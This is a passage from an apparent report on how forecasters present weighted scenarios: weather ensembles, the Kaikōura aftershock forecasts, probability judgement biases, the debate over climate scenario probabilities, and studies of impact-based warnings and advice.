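Two groups may differ greatly on a pressure map but bring the same weather to a particular town. Kiel and Colle give an example from forecasts made eight days before 24 November 2011. When they grouped the 90 members by rainfall, the largest group had little rain and contained 41 members, a weight of 46%. When they grouped the same members by surface pressure, the largest group also had little rain but contained only 23 members, or 26%. Many pressure patterns can produce a dry day, so the other dry members were placed in groups with wet ones and averaged with them. Someone planning outdoor work would have seen a much lower chance of a dry day from the pressure groups than from the rainfall groups.

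The simplest remedy is to group the members by the variable that matters to the user, which Ferranti and Corti recommend for anyone mainly interested in surface weather. Grouping is harder when the user cares about a consequence that the weather model doesn't calculate, such as the output of a wind farm. In *Ensemble Weather Forecasting Scenarios Tailored to Users' Needs*, Roubelat, Mounier and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to compress maps of the wind at 100 m into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the maps. The network must also predict wind farms' output from those numbers, so it has to preserve the differences in wind that affect power. In the version they presented in 2024, Roubelat, Joly and colleagues trained the network on five years of data from north-western France, sorted past weather into classes and assigned each ensemble member to a class. Members in the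 same class form a scenario.

The 2026 method produced more coherent scenarios than grouping by wind alone, and these scenarios better represented the relationship between wind and power. The team also considers the method useful for decisions, based on one case in which output changed rapidly. *Identifying probabilistic weather regimes targeted to a local-scale impact variable*, a 2024 paper on rainfall in Morocco, uses a similar network to define typical weather patterns.

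Tailored scenarios require records of the user's past impacts, which many towns don't have. They can also make coordination harder. If a grid operator and a flood agency group the same ensemble differently, each will have its own "scenario 1" with its own probability, and they may need to check the original ensemble members to find out whether they disagree.

Tailoring does not guarantee that a rare disaster will get its own scenario. Some methods isolate unusual members but can put more than half the ensemble into a single scenario. With one method that Kiel and Colle tested, the smallest group averaged 2 of the 90 members and the largest averaged 52. *Classification of Use Cases for Ensemble Weather Forecasts* argues that the right way to use an ensemble depends on the decision and on the user's risk tolerance and vulnerability to the weather. Users who can protect themselves cheaply against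 a very large loss are often better served by the probability of that loss than by a set of typical scenarios, though a forecaster can provide both.

### When the weights are probabilities

A reader can treat the weights as probabilities only if the scenarios exclude one another and together cover every possible outcome. K-means puts each ensemble member in exactly one group, so the shares add up to 100%, but the forecaster can still describe the groups in a way that makes them overlap or leaves out possible outcomes.

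Suppose the coastal town's forecaster writes "heavy rain, 40%" and "flooding, 10%". These overlap, because the flood would come from heavy rain, and adding them to get a 50% chance of trouble would count the flood twice. If the forecaster instead writes "about 5 mm, 60%" and "about 46 mm, 40%", the scenarios no longer overlap, but 25 mm of rain would fit neither. Stating the boundaries solves both problems:

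> Less than 25 mm of rain: 60%. From 25 to 65 mm: 30%. More than 65 mm: 10%.

These boundaries are roughly halfway between the averages of the three groups. Anyone with a rain gauge can check on Sunday which scenario happened. The wording also makes clear that 30% is the chance of a total between 25 and 65 mm, and that exactly 44 mm is very unlikely.

The scenarios may not cover what actually happens, as on the Red River in 1997. When Gainford and colleagues added radar observations to the ensemble as if they were an extra member, the observations often formed a group of their own, so the researchers assigned each observation to the nearest scenario. Under that rule, one scenario always counts as having happened, but a scenario's weight is only the chance that it will be the closest, and even the closest may be badly wrong. To give the chance that a scenario will be approximately right, a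 forecaster needs to leave some probability for "none of these", and can estimate it from how often past weather fell outside every group.

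## How people understand and misread weighted scenarios

In November 2016, after an earthquake, New Zealand's forecasters gave the public three weighted scenarios that were not mutually exclusive. Researchers had tried out a similar set of scenarios a month before the earthquake, and they later surveyed people who had used the forecasts.

### The Kaikōura scenarios

On 14 November 2016, an earthquake near Kaikōura, on New Zealand's South Island, ruptured 21 faults and caused a tsunami and thousands of landslides. GNS Science, the government-owned institute that forecasts the country's earthquakes, published three scenarios for the next 30 days, along with tables of expected aftershocks and maps of likely shaking. It initially put the earthquake at magnitude 7.5 and raised this to 7.8 on 16 November. The table compares the original scenarios, which Woods, McBride and colleagues (2017) reproduce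 in *Science to Emergency Management Response*, with those of 18 November.

| Scenario for the next 30 days | 15 November | 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Aftershocks continue but become less frequent | 99% | Over 99% |
| An earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more, but smaller than the one on 14 November | 15% | About 25% |
| An earthquake larger than the one on 14 November | 7% | Under 1% |

The figures for 18 November add up to about 125% because the scenarios overlap. GNS Science expected the aftershocks to dwindle whether or not a large earthquake interrupted them, and explained this at the end of the most likely scenario. A reader who expects the figures to total 100% will find them contradictory, because a 99% chance of dwindling aftershocks seems to leave only 1% for anything else. The Spinoff's *New post-Kaikoura calculations put chance of a 7+ aftershock* (2016) reprinted the full statement,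 which introduces the large earthquakes as possibilities "alongside" the most likely scenario.

The near-certain scenario also sounds more reassuring than it was. It included a 93% chance of at least one aftershock between magnitude 6.0 and 6.9, and in February 2011 an aftershock of about that size killed 185 people in Christchurch. Sorting the outcomes by the largest earthquake would have made this risk clearer and removed the overlap:

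> There is about a 5% chance that the largest earthquake in the next 30 days will be below magnitude 6.0, about a 70% chance that it will be from 6.0 to 6.9, about a 25% chance that it will be from 7.0 to 7.8, and less than a 1% chance that it will be above 7.8.

The 5% and 70% assume that aftershocks between 6.0 and 6.9 occur independently of larger ones (7% × 75% and 93% × 75%).

Comparing the two dates is also misleading, because GNS Science moved the boundary between the scenarios when it revised the original earthquake's magnitude. An earthquake of magnitude 7.6 counted as "larger" than the original on 15 November and "smaller" on 18 November. The stated chance of a large earthquake smaller than the original rose from 15% to 25%, while the chance of any earthquake of magnitude 7 or more hardly changed, from 23% to about 25%.

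The forecast period changed too. Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Earthquake forecasts and their applications following the M7.8 2016 Kaikoura earthquake*, report that after five weeks GNS Science issued only monthly and yearly forecasts. By then the earthquake had set off slow movements on other faults, which the models could not handle, so a group of experts estimated the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 7.8 or more within a year, and put it at 5%. A reader could not tell from this figure and the earlier "under 1%" whether the danger had grown, because 5% spread evenly over a year is about 0.4% a month. Even so, the change looks like a sharp rise, and Woods and colleagues describe it as an increase.

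People's tendency to expect an event late in the forecast period is a particular problem with aftershocks because they are most frequent at the start. After a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in Cook Strait in July 2013, forecasters gave a 30% chance of another above magnitude 6.0 within a week, and a 20% chance within 24 hours, so two-thirds of the week's risk fell on the first day. Adding the 24-hour figure helped people judge the immediate risk more accurately, according to an NZ Herald report on a survey of about 200 people in the Wellington area led by Emma Hudson-Doyle. The Kaikōura tables gave figures for a day, a week and a month, but the scenarios gave only the 30-day chance.

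### Who used the forecasts

About a month after the Kaikōura earthquake, researchers sent a 12-question survey to emergency managers, planners, responders and other staff at GNS Science and other agencies. *Forecasting for a fractured land* (Becker, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reports that agencies used the forecasts for many of the same purposes as after earlier earthquakes, such as deciding when people can safely enter buildings, where to put cordons and when to start repairs.

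*How do people use aftershock forecasts?* (Curry, 2020) reports that most respondents had seen a forecast. Many had used one at home, for instance when thinking about securing their furniture or their house's foundations. People at less technical agencies often struggled to understand the forecasts, and many respondents were unsure how to apply them to decisions about response and recovery.

The survey is weak evidence about the general public, because the respondents worked for agencies and some worked for the institute that issued the forecasts. They reported their own behaviour, and those who thought about securing a bookcase may not have done it. They had also received tables, maps and scenarios together, so their answers cannot show what the scenarios added.

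The evidence that the forecasts influenced the government is stronger. Scientists and engineers converted the aftershock probabilities into the chance of masonry falling into the street and killing people. The government drew on these estimates when it decided how to deal with unreinforced masonry buildings in central New Zealand. But the estimates were made for that decision from the underlying probabilities, so their use is little evidence that the three scenarios had any influence.

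### The Canterbury workshops

*Long-term communication of aftershock forecasts* (Wein, McBride and colleagues, 2024) describes the discussions at four workshops in October 2016, where researchers showed 21 people a set of test scenarios. Three workshops were in Christchurch, with three residents, seven emergency managers and six public health officials. The fourth, in Wellington, had five participants, most of them disaster researchers from Christchurch.

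The scenarios covered a year of the Canterbury earthquake sequence, which began with a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in 2010. They gave a 70% chance that no aftershock would reach magnitude 6, a chance of 27% or less that one would exceed it, and a 3% chance of an earthquake at least as large as the one in 2010. Unlike the Kaikōura scenarios, these were meant to be mutually exclusive.

Even so, some participants read the three scenarios as unrelated forecasts. An emergency manager suggested telling readers that one of the three would happen, and a health official imagined a cartoon inviting people to place their bets. Wein and colleagues recommend stating clearly that one of the scenarios will occur. That statement would have suited the test version but been wrong for the Kaikōura scenarios a few weeks later, two of which could occur together.

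Several participants thought three was a good number of scenarios. One emergency manager would have preferred a single sentence saying that earthquakes would probably become smaller and less frequent, but that a significantly larger one was possible. That would be quicker to read but would omit the odds. A resident and an emergency manager both wanted to hear about the worst case, even if its probability was 3%.

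Some people wanted one approximate probability and others wanted a range. One risk of giving a range is that the media may leave out the lower end, which they rarely reported in earlier research cited by Wein and colleagues. In a later update, GeoNet (2017), New Zealand's hazard monitoring service, gave both, putting the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in central New Zealand within a year at 6%, or about 1 in 16, with a range of 2% to 14%.

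Participants also wanted the scenarios to include impacts and advice on how to prepare. For the mildest scenario, one emergency manager wanted engineers' advice on whether crews inside a cordon should be ready to leave. For the most severe, the manager wanted to know where the earthquake would strike and how safe the buildings would be. Health officials and residents asked what they could do themselves. The Kaikōura statement did include some advice, such as leaving the coast immediately after a long or strong earthquake.

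The workshops had so few participants, all of whom had chosen to attend, that they can reveal a misreading but not how common it is. Participants were also asked for impacts and advice, but their answers do not show that they would act on them.

### Why a detailed scenario seems more likely

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, because every case that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. People often judge the more detailed scenario to be more probable anyway, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked one group of students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group for the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for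 a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

At a conference in 1982, one group of professional forecasters put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a break in relations together with a Soviet invasion of Poland at 0.47%, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a cause for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

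In *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited*, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) argue that many apparent errors come from the word "probable", which people can reasonably take to mean "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that errors became much rarer when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. The objection is less convincing for the flood question, where people gave numerical estimates, but it suggests that clear wording can prevent some of these errors.

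Details lower a scenario's probability most when the story is long. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10). The same applies to *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of rapid progress in AI. The Kaikōura forecasters avoided much of this problem by leaving details open. Their 25% probability covered any earthquake of the right size, on a mapped or unmapped fault, on land or at sea.

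Dividing an event into parts can also make it seem more likely. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explain this in *Support Theory*, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Suppose "a flood" has a support of 2 and "no flood" has 8, which gives a judged probability of 20%. If a forecaster lists snowmelt, ice jams and levee failure separately, people may think of causes they had overlooked. If each has a support of 1, the total for a flood becomes 3, and the judged probability rises to 3/11, or 27%.

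In one experiment, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%.

People give too little weight to outcomes that a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers removed several major causes from the list, the share people assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but rose only to 14%. Forecasters who add "none of these" to a set of scenarios are likely to underestimate it in the same way.

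The initial Kaikōura weights came largely from statistical models, so describing more kinds of earthquake would not have changed them. Describing more scenarios is more likely to distort the weights when experts choose them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that after experts worked through detailed scenarios, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to well over 100%.

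Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people tend towards giving every listed category an equal share of the probability. An outcome that the forecaster has divided into three scenarios can therefore get more total weight than an outcome left as a single scenario, even when the weights must total 100%. Forecasters can check for this by asking for the weights again with the outcomes divided differently.

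### When the story outweighs the number

Readers may pay more attention to a scenario's story than to its weight, even when the weight is right. Nathan Dieckmann, Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters tested this in two experiments, reported in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers Varying in Numeracy* (2009). Members of the public read intelligence forecasts of terrorist attacks. Each forecast gave a probability, and some also included a narrative of the evidence behind it.

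People at all levels of numeracy could use the stated probability when it came without a narrative. When a narrative was included, more numerate readers relied more on the probability, while less numerate readers concentrated on the narrative. Readers also made better use of the probability when it was given as a percentage than as a frequency or as both together. Ripberger and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either format in general, but forecasters who put a probability beside a narrative have some reason to choose a percentage.

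A reader who doubts the analyst may reasonably use the narrative to judge the evidence independently. But if the analyst has already used that evidence to reach the 10% estimate, a reader who raises the estimate because the evidence sounds alarming is counting it twice. The experiments measured how likely and how risky people thought an attack was, so they do not show whether a story would change a security decision.

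On 15 November, GNS Science compared the least likely Kaikōura scenario to the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake in Japan, whose tsunami killed thousands of people. Readers who think of Tōhoku may remember the tsunami and forget that the scenario had a probability of only 7%. By 18 November, GNS Science had dropped this comparison and added one between the 25% scenario and the 1931 Hawke's Bay earthquake, a magnitude 7.8 event that had a magnitude 7.3 aftershock about two weeks later. The Hawke's Bay case closely matches the size and timing of the scenario, so it helps readers picture what the forecasters meant.

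### Showing the weights in a picture

Forecasters could also show the weights by drawing the more likely outcomes more boldly. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with climate forecasts running to 2099.

Their first experiment, which analysed responses from 440 Americans, used no weights. It compared separate lines for 22 or 9 forecasts with shaded bands summarising all 22. People who saw 22 lines were generally better at choosing the picture that matched how the forecasts were spread. The difference was largest for evenly spread forecasts, when people who saw 22 lines were 64 percentage points more likely to choose correctly than those who saw a 50% band inside a 95% band. People who saw bands more often assumed that the forecasts clustered in the middle, even when they formed two groups. However, the answer options looked like line charts, which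 may have helped people who had just seen lines.

The second experiment's analysis included 796 people. The researchers gave each of nine lines a weight, shown by the line's thickness or opacity. Showing the weights neither harmed nor consistently improved people's understanding of the overall pattern. Fading the lines changed which outcomes people took seriously, but thinning them had little effect. In one comparison, when the least weighted lines had about a quarter of full opacity, people were 23 percentage points less likely to accept the highest forecast as a realistic upper limit. Very few said they couldn't see the faintest lines.

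These weights measured how many of the other forecasts lay nearby, not how probable each forecast was. People could already see this from how crowded the lines were, so the experiment cannot show whether readers would understand a weight that gave new information, such as a model's past accuracy. Zou and colleagues also did not test decisions.

They suggest that fading could keep outlying forecasts visible without making them seem as likely as the rest. That suits a reader who would otherwise overreact to an extreme line. But it could mislead someone who can protect cheaply against a large loss, because the faintest line may matter most to their decision. The warehouse owner, for example, should act at a 5% chance of flooding.

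### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Climate scientists have argued for more than two decades about whether to put probabilities on scenarios. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and called them equally sound, without giving any probabilities. Climate models using these scenarios projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C.

In *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers needed to know how likely the upper end of projected warming was. If the experts would not estimate this, he argued, users would make less informed guesses of their own. He showed how much such guesses could differ by combining the same emission scenarios with two sets of assumptions about how strongly the climate responds. The chance of warming above 3.5°C was 23% with one set and 39% with the other.

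Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001) that scientists cannot repeat history to see how often each path occurs, and that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. In their view, probabilities would therefore be opinions that looked like scientific results, and researchers should explore the full range of outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

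Their objection about choices is strongest when the reader makes the choice. A government deciding on its climate policy has little use for a probability that already includes a guess about what it will do. It needs conditional forecasts of how much warming would follow from each policy. A town planning a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions, so it needs to know how likely each emissions path is. The objection does not apply to earthquakes, since nobody chooses when a fault will rupture.

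People assigned probabilities to the scenarios even though they were published without any. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper (2001) treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Equal weighting is a strong assumption, because adding another high-emission scenario to the set raises the apparent chance of severe warming. Emily Ho, David Budescu and colleagues (2019) asked experts for their own estimates in *Not All Carbon Dioxide Emission Scenarios Are Equally Likely*. The experts disagreed widely, but they clearly did not consider all levels of emissions equally likely. This finding supports Schneider's argument that estimates are needed, though the experts' disagreement also supports his critics' worry about presenting one estimate as settled.

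Granger Morgan and David Keith (2008) argued in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* that the detailed storylines in scenarios make a few futures too easy to imagine and lead people to underestimate the range of others. They preferred to start from an outcome, such as a given level of emissions, and look for the routes that could lead to it. An analyst can then put a probability on a range of emissions, however they come about, instead of on one elaborate story.

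In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock (2020) propose keeping scenario stories and linking them to forecasts that people can check. Planners first imagine several different futures. For each one, they write a cluster of short-term questions about events that would suggest the world was heading that way, and forecasters put probabilities on the answers.

Suppose a council choosing a sea wall gives a 30% weight to a scenario of rapid ice loss. It thinks a particular ice shelf has an 80% chance of breaking up within five years in that scenario, and a 20% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a break-up is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. The weight on rapid ice loss should rise to 24/38, or about 63%, if the shelf breaks up in that time, and fall to 6/62, or about 10%, if it doesn't. The council can also check the weight before the five years are over. If good forecasters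 put the chance of a break-up at 50%, the council's 80% and 20% estimates imply a weight of 50% on rapid ice loss, so it should reconsider either the 30% weight or those estimates.

Short-term questions give forecasters a record that others can score, which a scenario for 2100 cannot provide for decades. But that record does not cover the council's 80% and 20%, which are judgements about how the short-term events relate to the distant future. A forecaster who is consistently right about ice shelves could still get those percentages wrong.

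## What impact information and specific advice add

Even a clear weighted scenario can leave people unsure how it would affect them and what to do about it. Participants in the Canterbury aftershock workshops asked for information on both. Weather services have begun to issue impact-based warnings, which cover the weather's effects, such as disrupted traffic or power cuts, as well as the weather itself (Potter, Harrison and Kreft, 2021, *The benefits and challenges of implementing impact-based severe weather warning systems*). Some services also advise people on what to do.

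A forecast wind speed or water level helps only people who can work out what it means for them, so information about impacts may matter. Weyrich's (2020) doctoral thesis on weather warnings, *To act or not to act*, uses Typhoon Haiyan as an example. In 2013, forecasters in the Philippines issued timely, accurate warnings of wind and rain, but people in the typhoon's path knew little about storm surges, and this delayed or hindered evacuations.

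Forecasters may not know what impacts the weather they predict will have. Potter, Kreft and Noble (2015) report in *Developing a risk-based severe weather warning system for New Zealand* that meteorologists are often unfamiliar with local vulnerability and wary of commenting on matters outside meteorology. Impact-based warnings therefore take extra work, so it matters whether people act on them.

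### One colour for two kinds of storm

The Met Office has issued impact-based warnings since 2011. Its forecasters judge how likely the impacts are and how severe they would be, then find the matching cell in a grid called a risk matrix. The cell's colour sets the warning level.

| Level | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| Red | Severe impacts are likely |
| Amber | Moderate impacts are likely, or severe impacts are possible but unlikely |
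| Yellow | Anything from likely minor impacts to unlikely severe ones |

This follows from the cost-loss rule. Suppose one amber warning means an 80% chance of £25,000 of damage and another means a 20% chance of £100,000. The average loss is £20,000 in both cases. Someone with a single precaution that would prevent either loss should make the same decision in both cases, so the warnings don't need different colours.

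Appropriate precautions depend on how severe the impacts are. Taylor, Summers and colleagues give examples based on Met Office guidance in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (2023). People should be ready for travel delays when impacts are low and cancel journeys that aren't urgent when they are moderate. When impacts are high, people may have to stay indoors for a long time. Someone who sees only "amber" can't tell whether to rearrange a trip or stock up on food. At the time of the paper, the Met Office published the matrix on its website, but its app and the news media typically showed only the colour.

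### Experiments with impact information

In *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, Potter, Kreft and colleagues (2018) asked 1,364 New Zealanders to imagine a windstorm. Half read a warning about wind speed and half read one about the storm's impacts. People who read about the impacts felt more threatened and concerned and had a better idea of what the storm could do, but they did not intend to take more protective action than those who read about wind speed.

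Weyrich found that people who read about the impacts were less likely to say they would do nothing differently and more likely to say they would look for further information. Most of the protective actions listed were modest, such as driving more carefully or securing loose items, and many people may take them in any strong wind.

Tests of US tornado warnings produced mixed results. The National Weather Service began using impact-based warnings widely in 2014, and Mark Casteel tested them in *Communicating Increased Risk* (2016). Students played a factory operator deciding whether to send workers to shelter, and they made the decision at three points as the warning unfolded. At the first point, the two versions of the warning were identical, and the students' decisions did not differ significantly. At the next two, one version also described the impacts, and students who received it were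 more likely to order workers to shelter. Both versions included the instruction to take shelter, so the experiment measured the effect of adding impacts to a warning that already told people what to do.

In surveys that Joseph Ripberger and colleagues ran in 2012 and 2013, describing worse tornado damage made people more willing to protect themselves, but descriptions beyond the third of six levels of severity had no significant further effect. Perreault and colleagues (2014) found that frightening tornado messages on television and radio did not change people's intentions, and that people found the ordinary messages more credible. Weyrich lists the hurricane storm surge experiment by Morss and colleagues (2018) among those in which impact information made people more likely to plan protective action.

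Perreault and Potter tested different messages, hazards and actions from the other studies, so Weyrich goes too far in arguing that weaknesses in their studies invalidate their results. Impact information seems to raise concern fairly consistently. Its effect on intentions probably depends on how much people already know about the hazard and whether they have an obvious way to protect themselves.

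### Separating impacts from advice

*Effects of impact-based warnings and behavioural recommendations for extreme weather events* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of advice by itself, which none of the four studies that Weyrich reviewed had done. The analysis covered 1,121 people from an online survey of German-speaking Switzerland. They imagined walking in the foothills of the Jura on a Sunday afternoon when their phone received a thunderstorm warning that forecast gusts above 120 km/h and hail 2 to 4 cm across. A random quarter of participants saw only this standard warning, while the others also saw a list of possible impacts, a list of recommendations, or both.

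The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree).

| Warning | "I would stop the hike at once" | "It is clear how I should respond" | "I am concerned for my safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.86 | 3.83 | 3.34 |
| With advice | 3.95 | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| With impacts | 4.01 | 3.95 | 3.50 |
| With both | 4.22 | 4.26 | 3.74 |

Adding both impact information and specific advice raised the intention to stop by 0.36 points, or a little under 0.4 of a standard deviation. Weyrich reports an effect size of 1.31 for the standard warning against the other three combined, but those averages differ by only 0.20 points, which is about 0.2 of a standard deviation. Most people who saw the standard warning were already close to agreeing that they would stop, which left limited room for improvement.

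Advice did more than impact information to help people know how to respond, while impact information did slightly more to make them intend to stop. The evidence for either one alone is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. Advice alone raised scores by 0.09 points over the standard warning, about the size of the standard error, although the abstract reports a significant effect on people's response. Impact information alone raised scores by 0.15 points, a little under two standard errors. The effects were clearer when one was added to the other. Adding impact information to advice raised scores by 0.27 points, and adding advice to impact information raised them by 0.21 points.

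The experiment tested general information rather than information written for hikers. The eight recommendations included getting out of the water and driving slowly on flooded roads, and the impacts included flooded underground garages and danger to boats. A short message written for people on a mountain path could have a larger effect.

### Adding likelihood to the warning

Taylor and colleagues tested whether people respond differently when they know which kind of amber warning they have received. In August 2019 they showed wind warnings to 550 people in London and in Yorkshire and the Humber. A third of participants saw only colours. The rest read a sentence stating how likely and how severe the impacts were (for example, a low likelihood of severe impacts), and half of them also saw the matrix. The table shows the average ratings for amber warnings.

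| What people saw | Likelihood (0–100) | Severity (0–100) | Concern (0–100) | Intention to act (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 58 | 54 | 54 | 3.2 |
| Text: moderate impacts likely | 60 | 56 | 51 | 3.1 |
| Text: severe impacts unlikely | 51 | 52 | 46 | 3.0 |
| Text and matrix: moderate impacts likely | 65 | 63 | 61 | 3.4 |
| Text and matrix: severe impacts unlikely | 53 | 60 | 54 | 3.2 |

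People paid attention to the likelihood and were less concerned about the unlikely storm. But they also expected it to be less severe than the likely one, although the text described worse impacts for it. The low probability seems to have affected their whole impression of the storm. This could be dangerous, because someone who expects an unlikely storm to be mild may prepare for the wrong thing. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their wording played down the possibility of severe impacts.

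The matrix raised concern compared with text alone, wherever the tick in it was, which suggests that people were responding partly to the sight of a coloured grid. For red warnings, neither the text nor the matrix made a significant difference, and intention was 3.7 or 3.8 in every format. Likelihood information did not increase trust in the forecast, although it had in the road-salting games.

The measure of intention combined seven actions, from checking for updates to leaving work early. A sensible response to an unlikely but severe storm would be to take the easy steps now and leave the disruptive ones until the forecast is clearer. The average across all seven actions could be the same for someone who planned to do this as for someone with a weak intention to do everything.

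Amber warnings worried Londoners more than people in Yorkshire and the Humber, possibly because northerners feel used to strong winds. The Met Office already takes regional vulnerability into account when it sets the warning level, so someone in Leeds who discounts an amber warning because the north copes well with wind is repeating that adjustment.

In an experiment by Mu and colleagues (2018), which Taylor and colleagues summarise, people understood and trusted a warning more when it came with a matrix than when they saw only the colour. But they did no better at deciding whether to pay for protection. One possible reason is that they couldn't compare a label such as "medium likelihood" with their cost-loss ratio, as people could with the percentages in the salting games.

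### Real wind warnings on a phone

All these experiments used imaginary storms. In *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (2020), Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues tested real wind warnings sent through Wetter-Alarm, a Swiss weather app, between December 2018 and February 2019. They randomly gave users either the standard warning or one with added impact information, and each warning linked to a short survey. The final sample included about 2,600 people.

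Just over half (1,426 people) said the warning affected their safety or daily routine. Of these, 35% had already adapted their plans, 26% had cancelled activities or otherwise protected themselves, and 30% still planned to do one or the other. The researchers scored these answers from 1 (no action planned) to 5 (protection already taken). The two warnings produced no detectable difference in the scores (p = 0.96). People who received the impact information were only slightly more concerned, and did not find the warning clearer or more credible.

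Scores were higher when the wind was stronger and when people read the warning closer to the event. Weyrich and colleagues infer that fear drives people's response to a real storm, and that a standard warning may be enough to trigger it. This is hard to judge because people scored 4 if they had adapted their plans but 2 if they intended to. People who read the warning the evening before had less reason to have acted yet, so scores would tend to rise as the storm approached even if nobody was afraid.

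The lack of a difference between the warnings also has several possible explanations. The added text was short, the users had chosen to install a weather app, and no very severe wind occurred that winter. The researchers also studied only people who found the warning relevant, so they would have missed any effect of impact information on whether people thought the warning concerned them.

The advice included in both versions might have left little for the impacts to add. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because impacts raised intentions in the thunderstorm survey even among people who already had advice. The severity of the weather may matter more, since the thunderstorm was far more dangerous than a moderate wind. Weyrich recommends reserving warnings with both impacts and advice for very severe weather, although the field experiment provides no evidence on such weather.

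The same team then repeated the experiment as a survey about an imaginary storm, with an almost identical set-up. *Do intentions indicate actual behaviour?* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) reports that the effect of the warning type did not differ significantly between the survey and the field, and concludes that surveys can be used to compare warnings. In its paper on the field experiment, published about a month later, the team advises caution about surveys because they may predict behaviour poorly.

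The comparison makes it less likely that impact-based warnings failed in the field merely because people didn't do what they intended. But it covers only one pair of messages, which made little difference to what people did, so it can't show whether a message that works well in a survey would also work in a storm.

A survey after a 2017 windstorm in Britain also found a gap between feeling at risk and acting. Taylor and colleagues say of this earlier work of theirs that people in amber-warning areas felt more at risk than those in yellow ones, but did not report doing more about it. Some respondents may have misread the map and got their own area's warning colour wrong.

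### Why intentions and actions differ

*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of experiments that changed people's intentions. A medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, about 0.36 of a standard deviation. The thunderstorm warning with both impacts and advice changed intentions about as much as those experiments did, so its effect on behaviour might be much smaller. This is only a rough guide, because much of the research on the gap concerns habits such as exercise, which people can give up over weeks, while a storm warning usually calls for one action within hours.

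When time is short, practical obstacles matter more. Weyrich describes research by Sharma and Patt (2012) which found that people's decisions about cyclone evacuation in coastal India depended heavily on how comfortable they had found the shelter before, and on whether they had lost property to crime while their village was empty. A better description of the cyclone would not have solved either problem. In studies of river floods in Germany, people's confidence that they could protect themselves mattered more than their wealth or their access to information.

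Emotion can also affect how people respond to warnings. In a study of evacuation during tsunami threats in Indonesia, McCaughey and colleagues found that feelings influenced people's decisions more than deliberate evaluation did. Gutteling and colleagues (2017) found that Dutch residents' emotions and the people around them were the main predictors of how they responded to a fire alert on their phones.

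People answering a survey about a hypothetical storm feel little fear, which may lead them to understate what they would do, but they also don't have to lose wages or leave home, which may lead them to overstate it. Researchers can't tell which error is larger without comparing the answers with what people do in real storms. Surveys can still rank two messages correctly if the errors are about the same for both, but the ranking is less reliable when one message is more frightening or recommends something harder to do.

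### What makes advice usable

People who are frightened and don't know what to do can put themselves in greater danger. During deadly tornadoes in Oklahoma in 2013, thousands of people fled in their cars despite years of official messages about the danger of being caught in a storm in a vehicle. Swiss experts told Weyrich that when hail is coming, many people lower their metal shutters to protect the windows, although hail damages the shutters more often than the glass. Describing the hail more vividly might only lead more people to do this.

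Advice is more useful when it is specific. Mileti and Darlington (1997) found that people were more likely to respond to an earthquake warning when it gave fuller guidance. Readers told to "take care in stormy weather" have to decide for themselves what that involves. The advice for the imaginary town in the first section included a street, the belongings to move and a deadline, so residents could tell whether it applied to them and whether they had followed it.

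Advice must also be feasible. An instruction to drive to high ground doesn't help a household without a car, and villagers who expect thieves may not leave until they know someone will guard their homes. Forecasters seldom know about such obstacles, so they need help from local emergency managers. Warnings could then include where to catch a bus or which shelter takes pets.

Timing matters because people need enough time to finish the task and a signal to begin. Psychologists call a plan that ties an action to a signal an implementation intention, for example "when the sirens sound, I will take the medicines and walk to the school". Such plans help people follow through because they have already decided what to do when the signal comes. Earlier notice isn't always better, however. Simmons and Sutter (2008) found that tornado warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced deaths, but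 that longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning.

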